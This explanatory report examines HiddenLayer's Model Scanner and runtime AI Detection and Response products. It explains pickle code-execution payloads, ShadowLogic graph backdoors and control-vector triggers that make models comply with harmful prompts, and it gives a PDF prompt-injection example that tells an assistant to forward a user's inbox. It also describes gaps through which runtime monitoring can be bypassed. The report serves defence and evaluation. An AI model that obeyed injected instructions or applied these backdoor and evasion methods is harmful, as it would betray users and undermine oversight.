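# HiddenLayer's AI security products: model scanning and AI detection and response

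## HiddenLayer, its platform and the attacks it addresses

HiddenLayer is a company in Austin, Texas, that sells software to protect artificial intelligence systems from attack. Three former colleagues from the antivirus firm Cylance founded it in March 2022. Its two oldest products are Model Scanner, which inspects a model file before anyone loads it, and AI Detection and Response (AIDR), which screens a running model's inputs and outputs. Both belong to a larger suite, which the company sold for years as the AISec Platform and now usually calls the AI Security Platform.

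### Two openings for attack

A trained model consists of many numbers, called weights, and a description of the calculations that use them. To share it, a developer saves both in a serialized model file, which others can download and load. Companies routinely take free models from public repositories and build on them, much as programmers reuse open-source code. Some model file formats are closer to programs than to data files such as spreadsheets, though most people think of them all as data.

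Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is the best-known case. A pickle file holds instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. These instructions can fetch a function by name and call it with whatever arguments the file's author chose. An attacker can therefore add a call that, for example, downloads a second program from a server. The victim's computer makes the call while loading the file, before the model has processed any input. The model itself is unchanged, so it works as expected afterwards. Hiep Dang, a HiddenLayer vice president who co-wrote a post on Microsoft's community site, names ransomware, leaked health records and stolen intellectual property among the possible results.

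A model in a format that rules out such calls can still contain hidden logic. Every model has a computational graph, the list of operations that turns its input into its output. Someone who edits the graph can add a branch that checks for a trigger, such as a particular mark in an image, and forces a chosen answer when it appears. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests will probably miss the change. In *Secure Every Model You Build, Buy, or Borrow*, HiddenLayer complains that vendors will not share their training data or fine-tuning methods, so buyers have little to go on beyond those tests and the model file itself.

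An attacker can also target a running model by sending it input, without access to the model file. If the model is predictive, meaning it returns a score or a label such as "fraud" or "not fraud", the attacker can send many slightly different queries, watch how the score changes, and work out which small change flips the answer. With enough queries, the attacker can also use the model's responses to train a copy of it.

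The usual attack against a language model is prompt injection, which uses text to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types that text himself. In an indirect injection, he plants it in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads while working for somebody else. For example, an employee asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's PDF, and white text on a white background tells the assistant to forward the employee's inbox. The attack works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved document as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. HiddenLayer's *Detect and Stop AI Threats at Runtime* includes retrieved content and tool output among the routes the company's runtime product has to watch. Prompt injection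 is more dangerous with agents, which are models that can run code or act in other systems, because a successful injection can lead to an action as well as a bad answer.

Recall is the share of these attacks that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Suppose a company receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 95 attacks and misses five. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, so about nine in ten alerts are wrong. A vendor can usually raise recall by lowering the threshold for an alert, but this also raises the false positive rate, so a high recall is of little use to a buyer without the other figure.

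### From Cylance to HiddenLayer

The founders, Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns and Jim Ballard, trace the company to a 2019 incident at Cylance, whose antivirus product used a neural network to decide whether a file was malicious. On its company page, HiddenLayer describes a "real-world" attack in which attackers exploited the model and could then make files that would evade detection and "infect every Cylance customer". In a post on the company's blog, *Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response*, Avendano (2022) writes that an adversary had created a "universal bypass".

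Neither account names the adversary, but the date, the product and the phrase "universal bypass" all fit the work of Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm whose researchers described their attack in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019). They reverse-engineered the software and found that it converted each file into about 7,000 numerical features, many of which depended on the text strings inside the file. They also found that Cylance had singled out a few programs for special treatment, including an online game later revealed as *Rocket League*. Guessing that the model might have learned to favour the game's strings, they bought the game, extracted the strings and appended them to malicious files. On a scale from −1000 (malicious) to +1000 (benign), this raised the score of the password-stealing tool Mimikatz from −852 to 999. The method worked on all ten of the top malware programs of May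 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, an independent body, confirmed the core of this in its vulnerability note, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The note gives a reported success rate of about 85%, alongside the 50% that Cylance found in its own tests. At either rate, according to the note, an attacker would need little effort. Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July 2019 and sent out a patch by 21 July. It also disputed the label "universal bypass", SC Media reported.

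The weakness was serious, but HiddenLayer's account makes it sound worse than it was. Neither Skylight nor CERT describes criminals using the method or customers suffering infections, and an attacker would still have had to get the doctored file onto a victim's machine. Skylight did most of its probing by calling Cylance's scoring function directly from a small program of its own. HiddenLayer's first product, which monitors queries to a deployed model, would probably have detected none of that probing, which complicates the company's origin story. CERT warned more broadly that detectors based on machine learning will stay open to manipulation, and it advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside them, which applies equally to a detector that guards another model.

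HiddenLayer came out of stealth on 19 July 2022 with $6 million in seed funding, in a round led by the security investor Ten Eleven Ventures (HiddenLayer, 2022). Its first product, Machine Learning Detection and Response (MLDR), monitored a model's traffic. It was named after endpoint detection and response, an established kind of software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of intrusion. According to Avendano, a small client wrapped the customer's model and sent every input, already converted into numbers, to HiddenLayer's cloud service along with the model's prediction. The service used hand-written heuristics and machine learning to detect suspicious patterns, such as one user sending a long series of nearly identical inputs. The customer could then slow or block that user, or return altered scores to make the attacker's measurements unreliable.

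Avendano reports one trial. The team ran MalwareRL, a public tool that keeps modifying malware until a classifier accepts it, against a model with MLDR attached. This produced "a flurry of alerts", but Avendano gives no count of missed attacks or false alarms. For the other attacks in the post, Avendano mostly describes how one could detect them.

By October 2022 the company had also announced Model Scanner. In 2023 the judges of the Innovation Sandbox, a start-up contest at the RSA security conference, named HiddenLayer "Most Innovative Startup", according to Austin Startups. That September the company raised a further $50 million.

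### The change of name and the platform in late 2026

HiddenLayer built MLDR when most commercial models were predictive. In March 2024, as companies were building on language models, HiddenLayer (2024) launched AI Detection and Response (AIDR) for Generative AI and described it as part of a platform "formerly known as MLDR". MLDR handled rows of numbers, and the company stressed that it could not reconstruct the original input. The new product intercepts traffic to and from a language model and can block it or raise an alert, so it has to evaluate prompts and replies. Test results for the 2022 product are therefore very weak evidence of how well AIDR recognises a prompt injection.

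A HiddenLayer data sheet still presents AIDR as protection for traditional predictive models as well as generative ones, but the company's product documentation defines it more narrowly, as a real-time monitor of language models' input and output. The name can also cause confusion, because in December 2025 CrowdStrike (2025), a much larger security company, made a separate product called Falcon AI Detection and Response, also abbreviated AIDR, generally available.

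That same month HiddenLayer reorganised its product catalogue. *Introducing Workflow-Aligned Modules in the HiddenLayer AI Security Platform* (Abdulhayoglu, 2025) matches the old product names to new "modules". There are four, including AI Discovery, which HiddenLayer (2025) had launched on 1 December. HiddenLayer's *The Most Comprehensive AI Security Platform* lists the same four today.

| Module | Earlier product name | Purpose |
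|---|---|---|
| AI Discovery | None | Finds the AI systems in use across an organisation and lists them |
| AI Supply Chain Security | Model Scanner | Checks models and related files before deployment |
| AI Attack Simulation | Automated Red Teaming for AI | Attacks the customer's own AI systems to expose weaknesses |
| AI Runtime Security | AIDR | Screens running models and agents, and can block traffic |

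Model Scanner covers the model file, and AIDR covers the running model. Both names are still in use after the reorganisation, and Abdulhayoglu includes them later in the same post in a list of console improvements. Discovery and attack simulation support these two products. Discovery finds models the security team does not know about, so that it can scan them, and a simulated attack can show where a defence is missing. HiddenLayer announced the attack simulation tool in November 2024 in *Security for AI Platform Expansion* (2024).

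Most of the development in 2026 has focused on agents. In March, HiddenLayer (2026) added functions to the runtime module for reconstructing an agent's session and stopping unsafe tool calls. Agent Harness Security, an extension for coding agents, followed later in the year. In the newest update, on 30 November, HiddenLayer (2026) announced further security and governance features for companies' agents.

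### Funding, customers and patents

On 2 September 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) announced a $100 million funding round. The investment firm Delta-v Capital led the round, and Ten Eleven Ventures, Morgan Stanley, Microsoft's venture fund M12 and Booz Allen Ventures took part. SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026) reports that the company has now raised a total of about $156 million.

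Alongside the announcement, HiddenLayer reported that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had grown more than tenfold and that more than 50 new customers had signed up for the platform. It describes these customers by sector, including banking, insurance, pharmaceuticals, airlines and the US defence and intelligence agencies. It also said its researchers held 39 granted patents and had 65 pending. SiliconANGLE reported that Sestito put the revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. Together, the two revenue figures imply that the growth started from a small base of less than $10 million a year earlier.

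HiddenLayer says that it supports "a leading frontier model provider" in securing more than 700 million weekly users. These are the provider's own users, and HiddenLayer has not named the provider or specified which of its products the provider runs or how much of the traffic passes through them. The claim could describe a very large deployment or a narrow one at a very large customer.

All of these figures measure adoption, which is a poor guide to detection quality. Customers buy security software for many reasons, including regulation and the lack of an obvious alternative, and few can measure recall on their own traffic because nobody tells them about the attacks that got through. Patents and partnerships are no better as guides. Patent examiners assess whether an invention is new and non-obvious, and don't test it against attacks. In August 2026, HiddenLayer joined Prometheus, a project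 that applies AI to nuclear energy and that the US Department of Energy chose for $60 million in funding over three years. HiddenLayer makes clear that this sum is for the whole project, which brings together four national laboratories, universities and more than 20 industry partners.

### The 2026 threat survey

HiddenLayer also publishes an annual survey, which its executives and website often quote as evidence of demand. HiddenLayer (2026) says the 2026 AI Threat Landscape Report, released in March, is based on a survey of 250 IT and security leaders. The report's web page, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (HiddenLayer, 2026), instead gives the figure as "500+ security professionals". The company does not explain the difference. The smaller number is safer to use because it appears with the word "survey" and the percentages.

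Respondents named malware in public model and code repositories more often than any other source of AI-related breaches (35%), yet 93% said their organisations still rely on open repositories. Agents accounted for one in eight reported breaches. Of all respondents, 31% did not know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the past 12 months. HiddenLayer wrongly describes this share as "over a third".

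Other answers concern how organisations manage the problem:

- 76% called shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without approval or tracking, a definite or probable problem, up from 61% in 2025.
- 73% reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls.
- 34% worked with an outside partner on detecting AI threats.
- 85% supported mandatory disclosure of breaches, and 53% admitted to having withheld a breach report for fear of the reaction.

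With 250 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the breach figures presumably come from the smaller group that reported a breach. The answers are also opinions and recollections, collected by a company that sells protection against these attacks. The 35% figure for repositories reflects what security managers believe happened to them rather than how often malicious model files turn up in practice. Nearly a third of respondents were unsure whether they had been breached at all, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

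## How Model Scanner checks a model file

HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Release Notes* (2025) cover changes from June 2024 to version 25.9.0, released on 30 September 2025. Newer versions exist. HiddenLayer's *Airgap Release Notes* (2025) describe version 2025.11.03 of an edition for networks without internet access. devops-actions' *Model Scanner* (2026), a page that tracks add-ons for the code-hosting site GitHub, records an April 2026 update to HiddenLayer's add-on. Neither source lists new detections, so the scanner may now detect things that are not in its 2025 documentation.

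### From download to verdict

A data scientist who wants a free image model from Hugging Face, a public repository, can upload the file to HiddenLayer's web console or give the scanner the repository's address so it can fetch the files. HiddenLayer's *Command-Line Arguments* also lists local folders and cloud storage at Amazon, Google and Microsoft as possible sources. In *Securely Introducing Open Source Models into Your Organization*, Pearcy (2025) proposes that the company take over this step by blocking direct downloads and having staff request models through a form. An automated pipeline then scans each model and either stores it in an approved place or flags it for review.

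Companies can also run the scanner on their own servers. There, according to HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner API*, a coordinating program starts a short-lived job in an isolated container for each scan. This isolation is sensible because the scanner has to parse hostile files and its parser may have flaws.

The scanner first identifies the file's format and reports an error if it doesn't support it. Since February 2025 it has recognised, but not scanned, many of the files that accompany a model: documentation, Python and shell scripts, settings files and plain text. This reduced error messages, but an attacker can put malicious code in these files. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer found a repository impersonating an OpenAI release, with malicious code in the accompanying files and not in the model's weights. Six other repositories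 used nearly identical code. If such a loader is a Python script, a scanner using the February 2025 list would skip it.

Many model files are archives with other files inside. A PyTorch model, for example, is usually a ZIP file that holds a pickle and the weights. Since November 2024, the scanner has unpacked ZIP files up to three levels deep and scanned the contents of each level. The release notes don't cover how it handles files at the fourth level. In *Malice in Chains*, a conference talk, HiddenLayer researcher Janus (2024) lists one form of nesting, pickles inside pickles, as a way to evade scanners and says attackers already use it.

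The scanner then compares the contents with its detection rules. Each match produces a finding with a category, a severity and, for a publicly catalogued software flaw, its CVE number. The scanner can write results in its own format or in SARIF, a standard format for code-checking tools. The company's policy then determines the verdict based on the findings. The console has displayed this verdict as "Compliant" or "Non-Compliant" since a September 2025 release, which also removed the older keywords "safe" and "unsafe". The new terms are more accurate because a clean scan means only that no rule produced a finding the policy forbids.

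By default, the command-line scanner returns 0, meaning success, even when it finds malware, unless the user adds the option `--detections-are-errors`. A build pipeline normally determines whether a step succeeded from the number the program returns, so it can produce a report describing the malware and still continue. The add-on for the build tool Jenkins lets the user choose the severity at which the build fails and whether an unsupported file should also fail it, according to Jenkins' *HiddenLayer Model Scanner*.

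### Reading a pickle without running it

Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) calls the instructions in a pickle file opcodes. A harmless pickle that prints "hello" when loaded needs six opcodes in the oldest version of the format.

| Instruction | What Python does on loading the file |
|---|---|
| GLOBAL `builtins print` | Fetches the function `print` |
| MARK | Notes where the function's arguments begin |
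| STRING `'hello'` | Puts the word "hello" in memory |
| TUPLE | Bundles the arguments together |
| REDUCE | Calls the function, so "hello" appears on the screen |
| STOP | Ends the file |

A scanner can decode the same six instructions as text without running them, so nothing appears on the screen. The first line shows which function the file fetches, the third shows what the function will receive, and the fifth shows that a call will take place. If the first line named a function that runs system commands, the scanner would detect that in the same way.

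Interpreting this information is harder, because harmless models also fetch and call functions. Flagging every call would mean flagging nearly every PyTorch model, so the scanner has to tell dangerous functions from ordinary ones.

Dynamic analysis means running a file in a sealed environment and watching what it does. A 2024 HiddenLayer data sheet says Model Scanner combines "static detection, dynamic analysis & artificial intelligence techniques". The release notes, command-line manual, table of detection categories and current product page don't mention running model files. A later platform data sheet mentions "behavioral analysis", but as a defence against prompt injection and attacks on running models. None of these documents withdraws the 2024 claim or explains how the dynamic analysis worked. The detections they describe are all consistent with a scanner that reads files without running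 them.

### The eleven categories

HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* divides the findings into eleven categories. In the table below, "pickle group" means pickle, its variants Cloudpickle, Dill and Joblib, and the formats PyTorch, NumPy, HDF5 and NeMo.

| Category | Severity | What the file could do | Formats listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code execution | Critical | Run the attacker's code on loading | Pickle group, Keras, GGUF, R, skops |
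| Suspicious functions | High | Combine functions that are harmless alone into an attack | Pickle group |
| Network requests | High | Contact a server on loading | Pickle group |
| Graph payload | High | Follow hidden logic in the computational graph | ONNX |
| Arbitrary read access | High | Leak sensitive data on loading | ONNX |
| Decompression vulnerabilities | High | Exploit flaws in the handling of archives | Keras, NeMo, Safetensors, TensorFlow, ZIP |
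| Denial of service | Medium | Disrupt the computer that loads it | Pickle group |
| Directory traversal | Medium | Reach files outside its own folder | ONNX |
| Repository sideloading | Medium | Fetch code or model parts from an unexpected place | JSON settings files |
| Suspicious file format | Medium | Hide from detection behind altered structures | Pickle group |
| Embedded payloads | Low | Carry malware among the model's weights | HDF5, Safetensors |

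HiddenLayer bases its ratings on how easy an attack is and how much harm it can do. It rates arbitrary code execution Critical because it considers the attack easy and the results severe. A graph payload can also have "critical outcomes", but it may be harder to build, so it is rated High. Repository sideloading uses a feature that Hugging Face deliberately allows, in which a settings file points to code stored elsewhere. This is dangerous because that code never passes through the checks on the original repository.

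Embedded payloads have a Low rating even though the documentation describes them as easy to plant and as a way to spread malware. This is probably because malware stored among a model's weights does nothing until other code extracts and starts it, and that code would count as arbitrary code execution. HiddenLayer demonstrated the full attack in *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, 2022), which examined whether ransomware could travel inside a model without antivirus software noticing. The company deployed a sample of the Quantum ransomware from a model file on a Windows 10 machine, and published a detection rule for executable code in pickles alongside the demonstration.

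The threat also appeared outside demonstrations. HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023) analyses hijacked models that open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer through which an outsider can type commands. The company acknowledges that security testers may have made some of them.

The ratings are also judgments that HiddenLayer can revise. In March 2025 it lowered its rating for embedded payloads from Medium to Low and raised its rating for suspicious functions from Medium to High. A pipeline set to fail at High would have passed a model with a suspicious function in February and rejected the same model a month later. The same pipeline would also let repository sideloading through today.

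### A list that grows

The release notes show how coverage expands, usually one dangerous function or software flaw at a time:

- In July 2024 HiddenLayer added four functions that a pickle could use to run code. It also added support for GGUF, a format for language models, with detections for two known flaws. One was a memory error in the program llama.cpp. The other lay in the chat template, a short piece of code in the file's metadata that formats conversations.
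- In September 2024 it added three more pickle functions.
- In December 2024 it added `numpy.f2py.diagnose.run_command`, a function from the numerical library NumPy, and support for skops, a format that its makers recommend as secure.
- In April 2025 it added functions from `pyrepl`, `venv` and `ultralytics`, and a detection for CVE-2025-1550. This flaw let an attacker run code through a settings file inside a Keras model, even when the user had switched on Keras's safe mode.

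This pattern suggests that the pickle rules work at least partly as a blocklist, a list of functions known to be dangerous. Python has a vast number of libraries, and an attacker can get past a blocklist with a single function that runs commands and isn't on the list. An allowlist, which accepts a few functions that models need and flags all others, would catch that function but raise more false alarms. HiddenLayer doesn't publish its rules, so the scanner may well use both. Broader categories such as suspicious functions or network requests could also catch an attack that uses an unlisted function. Still, each addition is a fair sign that the previous version handled that function less well, so a model that passed in November 2024 is worth scanning again.

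In the 2024 data sheet, HiddenLayer also promises to find "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws not yet public), and the platform's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes the same claim. HiddenLayer's researchers find flaws in model formats, and the company could add a rule for a flaw before publishing it. The documentation doesn't describe a method for recognising flaws that nobody at HiddenLayer has found.

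Model Scanner also raised false alarms. Two releases in November 2024 addressed this. One revised the pickle rules, and the other stopped the scanner from applying detections to the wrong file types. HiddenLayer doesn't give false alarm rates from before or after these releases.

### Logic in the graph

The attacks described so far rely on code in the file or on a flaw in the software that opens it. On 10 October 2024, HiddenLayer's *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* announced ShadowLogic, a way to plant a backdoor in a model's computational graph.

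HiddenLayer's first demonstration used ResNet, a common image classifier. The researchers added a branch that checks for pure red pixels and, if it finds any, forces the answer "tench", a kind of fish. The altered model gave eleven ordinary pictures the same labels as the original model did, but labelled all eleven "tench" when they had a small red square in the corner. The researchers also altered YOLO, which locates objects in video, so that it stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was in view. They made the small language model Phi-3 produce a fixed sentence in response to a secret phrase.

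HiddenLayer then added Model Scanner's first detections for such backdoors on 24 October 2024. They covered ONNX, a widely used exchange format that stores the graph in the file. HiddenLayer added three more rules in March 2025 and others that summer.

An attacker can also put a backdoor in the weights by training the model on doctored examples. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) compared the two kinds on a small network that decides whether a picture contains a person. Both backdoors were meant to make the network miss the person when the picture contained a red square. The researchers then trained both models further on clean data, as a customer adapting a downloaded model would.

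| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Success of the red square |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Backdoor in the graph | 76.8% | 100% |
| Backdoor in the graph, after clean training | 77.4% | 100% |
| Backdoor in the weights | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Backdoor in the weights, after clean training | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Ring and Divyanshu's figures show that clean training removed the learned backdoor, although they write only that it more than halved the backdoor's effect. The red square had a 35.7% success rate after clean training, compared with 36.2% on the original model. But comparing ShadowLogic with this backdoor makes ShadowLogic look better than it should. The learned backdoor was crude and lowered the model's accuracy by nine points, which an owner might notice, and a single small network is weak evidence about learned backdoors in general.

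The scanner has been able to detect control vectors since April 2025. A language model's tendencies, such as its readiness to refuse a request, correspond roughly to directions in the numbers it computes internally, and adding a vector along such a direction strengthens or weakens the tendency. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added such a vector to the graphs of Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 as a backdoor that took effect only after a trigger phrase. The unmodified models resisted every harmful prompt in the test. With the backdoor active, the attack succeeded on 62% of the prompts for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama.

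The trained weights don't change, so checking only the weights will find nothing wrong. Schulz and colleagues therefore recommend hashing the whole graph, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if any operation changes. This works well when the buyer has a trusted original to compare with, but it can't detect a backdoor that the model's original publisher built in.

HiddenLayer reports that Model Scanner detects backdoors the company built itself. Ring and Divyanshu show it detecting their backdoor, and Divyanshu (2026), in *Agentic ShadowLogic*, shows it detecting one that redirected an agent's web requests through an attacker's server while the user saw a normal answer. Each is a single example from the company that wrote both the attack and the detection rule. The documented coverage is also narrower than the threat. HiddenLayer's table lists all model formats as vulnerable to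 graph payloads but includes only ONNX files under that category, although the method also works in TensorFlow, CoreML and OpenVINO, according to the original research.

### Behaviour learned in the weights

None of the eleven categories covers a backdoor that a model learned in training. Embedded payloads come closest, but that category covers malware stored among the weights, not weights that make the model misbehave. A learned backdoor adds no suspicious function or extra branch. The file contains the usual operations and a very large set of weights, some of which differ from what honest training would have produced. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article from the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Patel call the triggers for such backdoors nearly invisible to static analysis.

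HiddenLayer's marketing is unclear on this point. The current product page lists "backdoored weights" among the common risks of open-source models, and the 2024 data sheet says the scanner inspects a model's tensors, the arrays that hold its weights, for tampering. The data sheet also describes storing a known-good version of a model as a baseline. A baseline can show that the weights were changed later, but not that they were already bad when the customer received them. Based on the documentation, Model Scanner covers malicious code in many formats and hidden graph logic in ONNX, but other tools are needed to check learned behaviour.

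### The bill of materials and Model Genealogy

Two newer features, both announced in April 2025, describe a model whether or not it is malicious (HiddenLayer, 2025). One is the AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which reached customers in May. It is an inventory that the scanner generates for every model in CycloneDX, an existing standard for listing software components. If a component turns out to have a flaw, a company can search its inventories for affected models instead of reopening every file.

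HiddenLayer says the inventory covers components, datasets and dependencies. The dataset coverage is doubtful, because a model file rarely contains a reliable record of its training data, and the scanner is unlikely to identify datasets the publisher left out. An article in Red Hat Research Quarterly describes AI bills of materials as a critical tool but "far from standard".

Model Genealogy, which identifies a model's family, began as a by-product of ShadowLogic. In their blog post *ShadowGenes*, Schulz and Evans (2025) recall downloading more than 50,000 models to keep false positives low, and noticing that they could recognise a model's family from a picture of its graph. For example, certain patterns of operations repeat throughout a ResNet and look much the same in any file format.

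Their paper, also titled *ShadowGenes*, describes a procedure for this. The software converts the file's graph into a common form and groups each unbranched sequence of operations into a block. It then searches for signatures, each of which specifies certain blocks, the connections between them and how often the pattern must repeat. Wildcards allow for small variations. The signatures correctly identified 96.4% of 1,483 ONNX models, with seven false positives. The method did much worse on some model families, recognising only eight of fifteen MNASNet models.

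These figures are probably too favourable for models that Schulz and Evans had not seen, because they refined the signatures after looking at errors on the collection and relabelled some models by their file names when the original labels proved too broad. New model families also need new signatures, though Schulz and Evans wrote two for the language model ModernBERT within an hour.

Signatures built on recent ONNX files missed older ones because older versions of the format spell out layer normalisation, a common step, as several smaller operations, which gives the same calculation a different pattern in the graph. An attacker can change a graph's pattern in this way on purpose, as Schulz and colleagues did in the control-vector research when they disguised their trigger as ordinary operations. HiddenLayer has not published how many such rewritten payloads its graph rules catch.

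HiddenLayer's announcement said Genealogy would track how models "were trained, fine-tuned, and modified over time". The published method, which matches graphs, can't do that alone, since fine-tuning normally changes a model's weights but not its graph, so the original and fine-tuned models look identical. The product released in August 2025 may use additional information, because it supports Safetensors as well as ONNX, and a Safetensors file stores weights but no graph.

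## How AI Detection and Response screens a running system

MLDR, the first version of HiddenLayer's runtime product, worked on numerical data. Language models take in text, so its successor, AIDR, needed different detectors and access to much more of the customer's data.

### Spotting attacks on predictive models

A single query from an attacker usually looks like any other customer's query, but a long series of them can give the attacker away. Avendano ran public attack tools against several predictive models and suggested what to look for in each case:

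- To fool an image classifier, an attacker can change one pixel at a time and keep the changes that lower the model's confidence. The team used this method to make a model misjudge the gender of people in photographs. It produces large batches of almost identical images.
- To get past a fraud check, an attacker can search for the exact point at which the answer flips. The distances between one requester's successive inputs then become unusually small.
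- To copy a model, an attacker can send queries that do not resemble each other, so the defender compares recent inputs and predictions with the model's normal traffic.

HiddenLayer keeps its detection rules secret and ran them in its own cloud, partly so that attackers could not study them. The second method groups queries by requester, so an attacker with many accounts could evade it. Comparing all traffic with the usual pattern could still reveal the attack, unless the attacker works slowly.

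The company also presented the design as good for privacy. SecurityWeek's *Startup raises $6M to develop machine learning detection and response (MLDR) platform* reported at the launch that the product needed no access to the customer's model or training data. The company further said that it could not reconstruct inputs from the numbers it received. This assurance is more convincing for photographs than for tables, because a bank's record of a payment, for example, is already mostly numbers, and some may reach the model almost unchanged.

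### The path of one prompt

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot about a loan and includes a Social Security number. The bank routes its traffic through a gateway, a program between its applications and the models they use. Two gateway makers document how they connect to AIDR, in LiteLLM's *HiddenLayer Guardrails* and in a guide from TrueFoundry. With TrueFoundry's gateway, the message takes this path:

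1. The gateway holds the message and sends it to HiddenLayer with the rest of the conversation, including the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.
2. AIDR runs its detectors and applies the bank's policy. It can report nothing, report a detection, redact part of the text or block the request.
3. The bank has chosen to redact Social Security numbers, so HiddenLayer returns the message with a label in place of the number. The gateway passes this version to the model.
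4. The model answers, and the gateway sends the answer to HiddenLayer for a second check, with the request as context.
5. The customer receives the answer, unless the policy blocks it.

Detecting an attack does not by itself stop it. If the bank's policy lists prompt injection under "Detect" but not "Block", AIDR records the attack and the gateway still sends the prompt to the model.

LiteLLM also lets a customer run the input check and the model call at the same time, with the gateway holding the answer until the check finishes. This saves time, but the model processes the prompt before the check has determined whether it is an attack. This matters little if the gateway can discard the answer, but it could matter more if the model can use tools during the call.

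Customers' settings can leave other gaps. TrueFoundry skips the output check for streamed responses, which many chatbots use to show text as the model writes it. When HiddenLayer's service fails, the gateway can block all guarded requests, which stops the chatbot, or let them through unscanned, and the customer must choose between the two. TrueFoundry's older connection to HiddenLayer let requests through by default.

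### Prompt Analyzer and the proxy

HiddenLayer's *Endpoints and Modes of Operation* describes two ways to use AIDR without such a gateway. Both use the same detection algorithm but differ in who acts on the result.

The Prompt Analyzer returns a true-or-false verdict. It takes no action, so the customer's developers must write the code that blocks a bad prompt. They can call the analyzer wherever they like, for example to check each document an assistant retrieves before the model reads it. If they forget to check one route into the model, or ignore the verdict, AIDR offers no protection there.

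The proxy sits between the application and the model and enforces the policy itself. In the simplest setup, a developer replaces the model's address with the proxy's, and the application receives answers in the same format as before. A second setup adds HiddenLayer's findings to each answer, which may require changes to the application. The proxy supports fewer models than the Prompt Analyzer because it depends on OpenAI's message format. Customers have to run the proxy on their own servers, but HiddenLayer also offers the Prompt Analyzer as a cloud service.

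HiddenLayer made a newer interface, the Interactions API, generally available in September 2025, according to the *AI Detection & Response Release Notes* (2025). A month later it added the recommended action and threat level to the API's response. The gateways work this way, with HiddenLayer applying the policy and the customer's gateway carrying out the decision.

### The detectors

HiddenLayer's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the method behind each main detector.

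| Detector | Checks | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input | A classifier trained on public and private data |
| Personal data | Input and output | Text patterns, including any the customer adds |
| Code | Input and output | Text patterns for 25 programming languages |
| Links | Input and output | A text pattern |
| Guardrail activation | Output | A signal from the model's provider, or a known refusal phrase |

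A text pattern describes the shape of a string, such as three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits for a Social Security number. Checking text against patterns is fast and easy, but it finds only strings with a predictable shape. It would probably miss a sentence that reveals a named person's illness.

The last detector looks for requests that the model or its provider has already refused. HiddenLayer reads a dedicated refusal field in the responses of providers that offer one. In November 2024 it added support for Google's Gemini and noted that Anthropic had no such field. In February 2025 it began detecting refusals from the wording of the answer, which also covers refusals caused by a customer's own system prompt. Security teams can use these findings to learn about failed attacks, which is useful because the attacker may try again.

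Only the prompt injection detector uses a trained classifier, and it checks only the input. If it misses an attack, the output detectors can catch it only if the answer contains something they look for. If an attacker got a chatbot to promise a huge discount in ordinary prose, the output detectors would probably miss it.

Pearcy (2025), in *LLM Security 101*, explains why HiddenLayer wants a separate classifier. A model's trained refusals come from the same model the attacker is manipulating, so a successful injection also weakens its ability to refuse. A separate classifier doesn't have to follow the instructions in the text it is classifying. But Pearcy concedes that many closed-source products struggle with short prompts and prompts that contain no explicit attack technique, and recommends a strong system prompt as a second layer.

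### Direct and indirect injection

The proxy runs direct and indirect injections through the same classifier and treats both as plain text. This makes practical sense because the protected model also receives everything as text, and an order to disregard the developer's rules is suspicious wherever it appears. The customer's application also may not track where each passage came from.

Some instructions are harmful only because of who wrote them. "Send the March invoices to this address" is an ordinary request from an employee but an attack in a supplier's PDF. A classifier given only the sentence has to flag both or pass both. The sentence also contains no explicit attack technique, so it is the kind of prompt that Pearcy concedes is difficult.

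The newer interface could narrow this gap. TrueFoundry sends each message with its role, so HiddenLayer can distinguish the system prompt, the user's words, the model's replies and tool results. At least one detector uses these roles, treating personal data more strictly in the model's messages than in the user's. HiddenLayer has not said whether the injection classifier also uses them.

A message's role also doesn't always show where its text came from. If an application pastes a retrieved document into the user's message, the document has the user role too. When a model calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, TrueFoundry sends HiddenLayer the model's arguments for the call as user messages.

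### The classifier patent

HiddenLayer applied for a patent on a classifier of this kind on 14 March 2024, five days before it announced AIDR for generative AI. The US patent office granted the patent, *Generative artificial intelligence model prompt injection classifier*, a year later as number 12,248,883. Its four inventors include HiddenLayer co-founder Tanner Burns.

The method first converts the prompt into sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Two differently worded requests to reveal a secret should therefore have similar embeddings. A classifier, trained on prompts that people have labelled as malicious or benign, takes these numbers and returns a score that is near 1 if the prompt is probably malicious and near 0 if it is probably benign. The patent allows several types of classifier, from logistic regression, a simple statistical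 method, to XLNet, a neural network for language.

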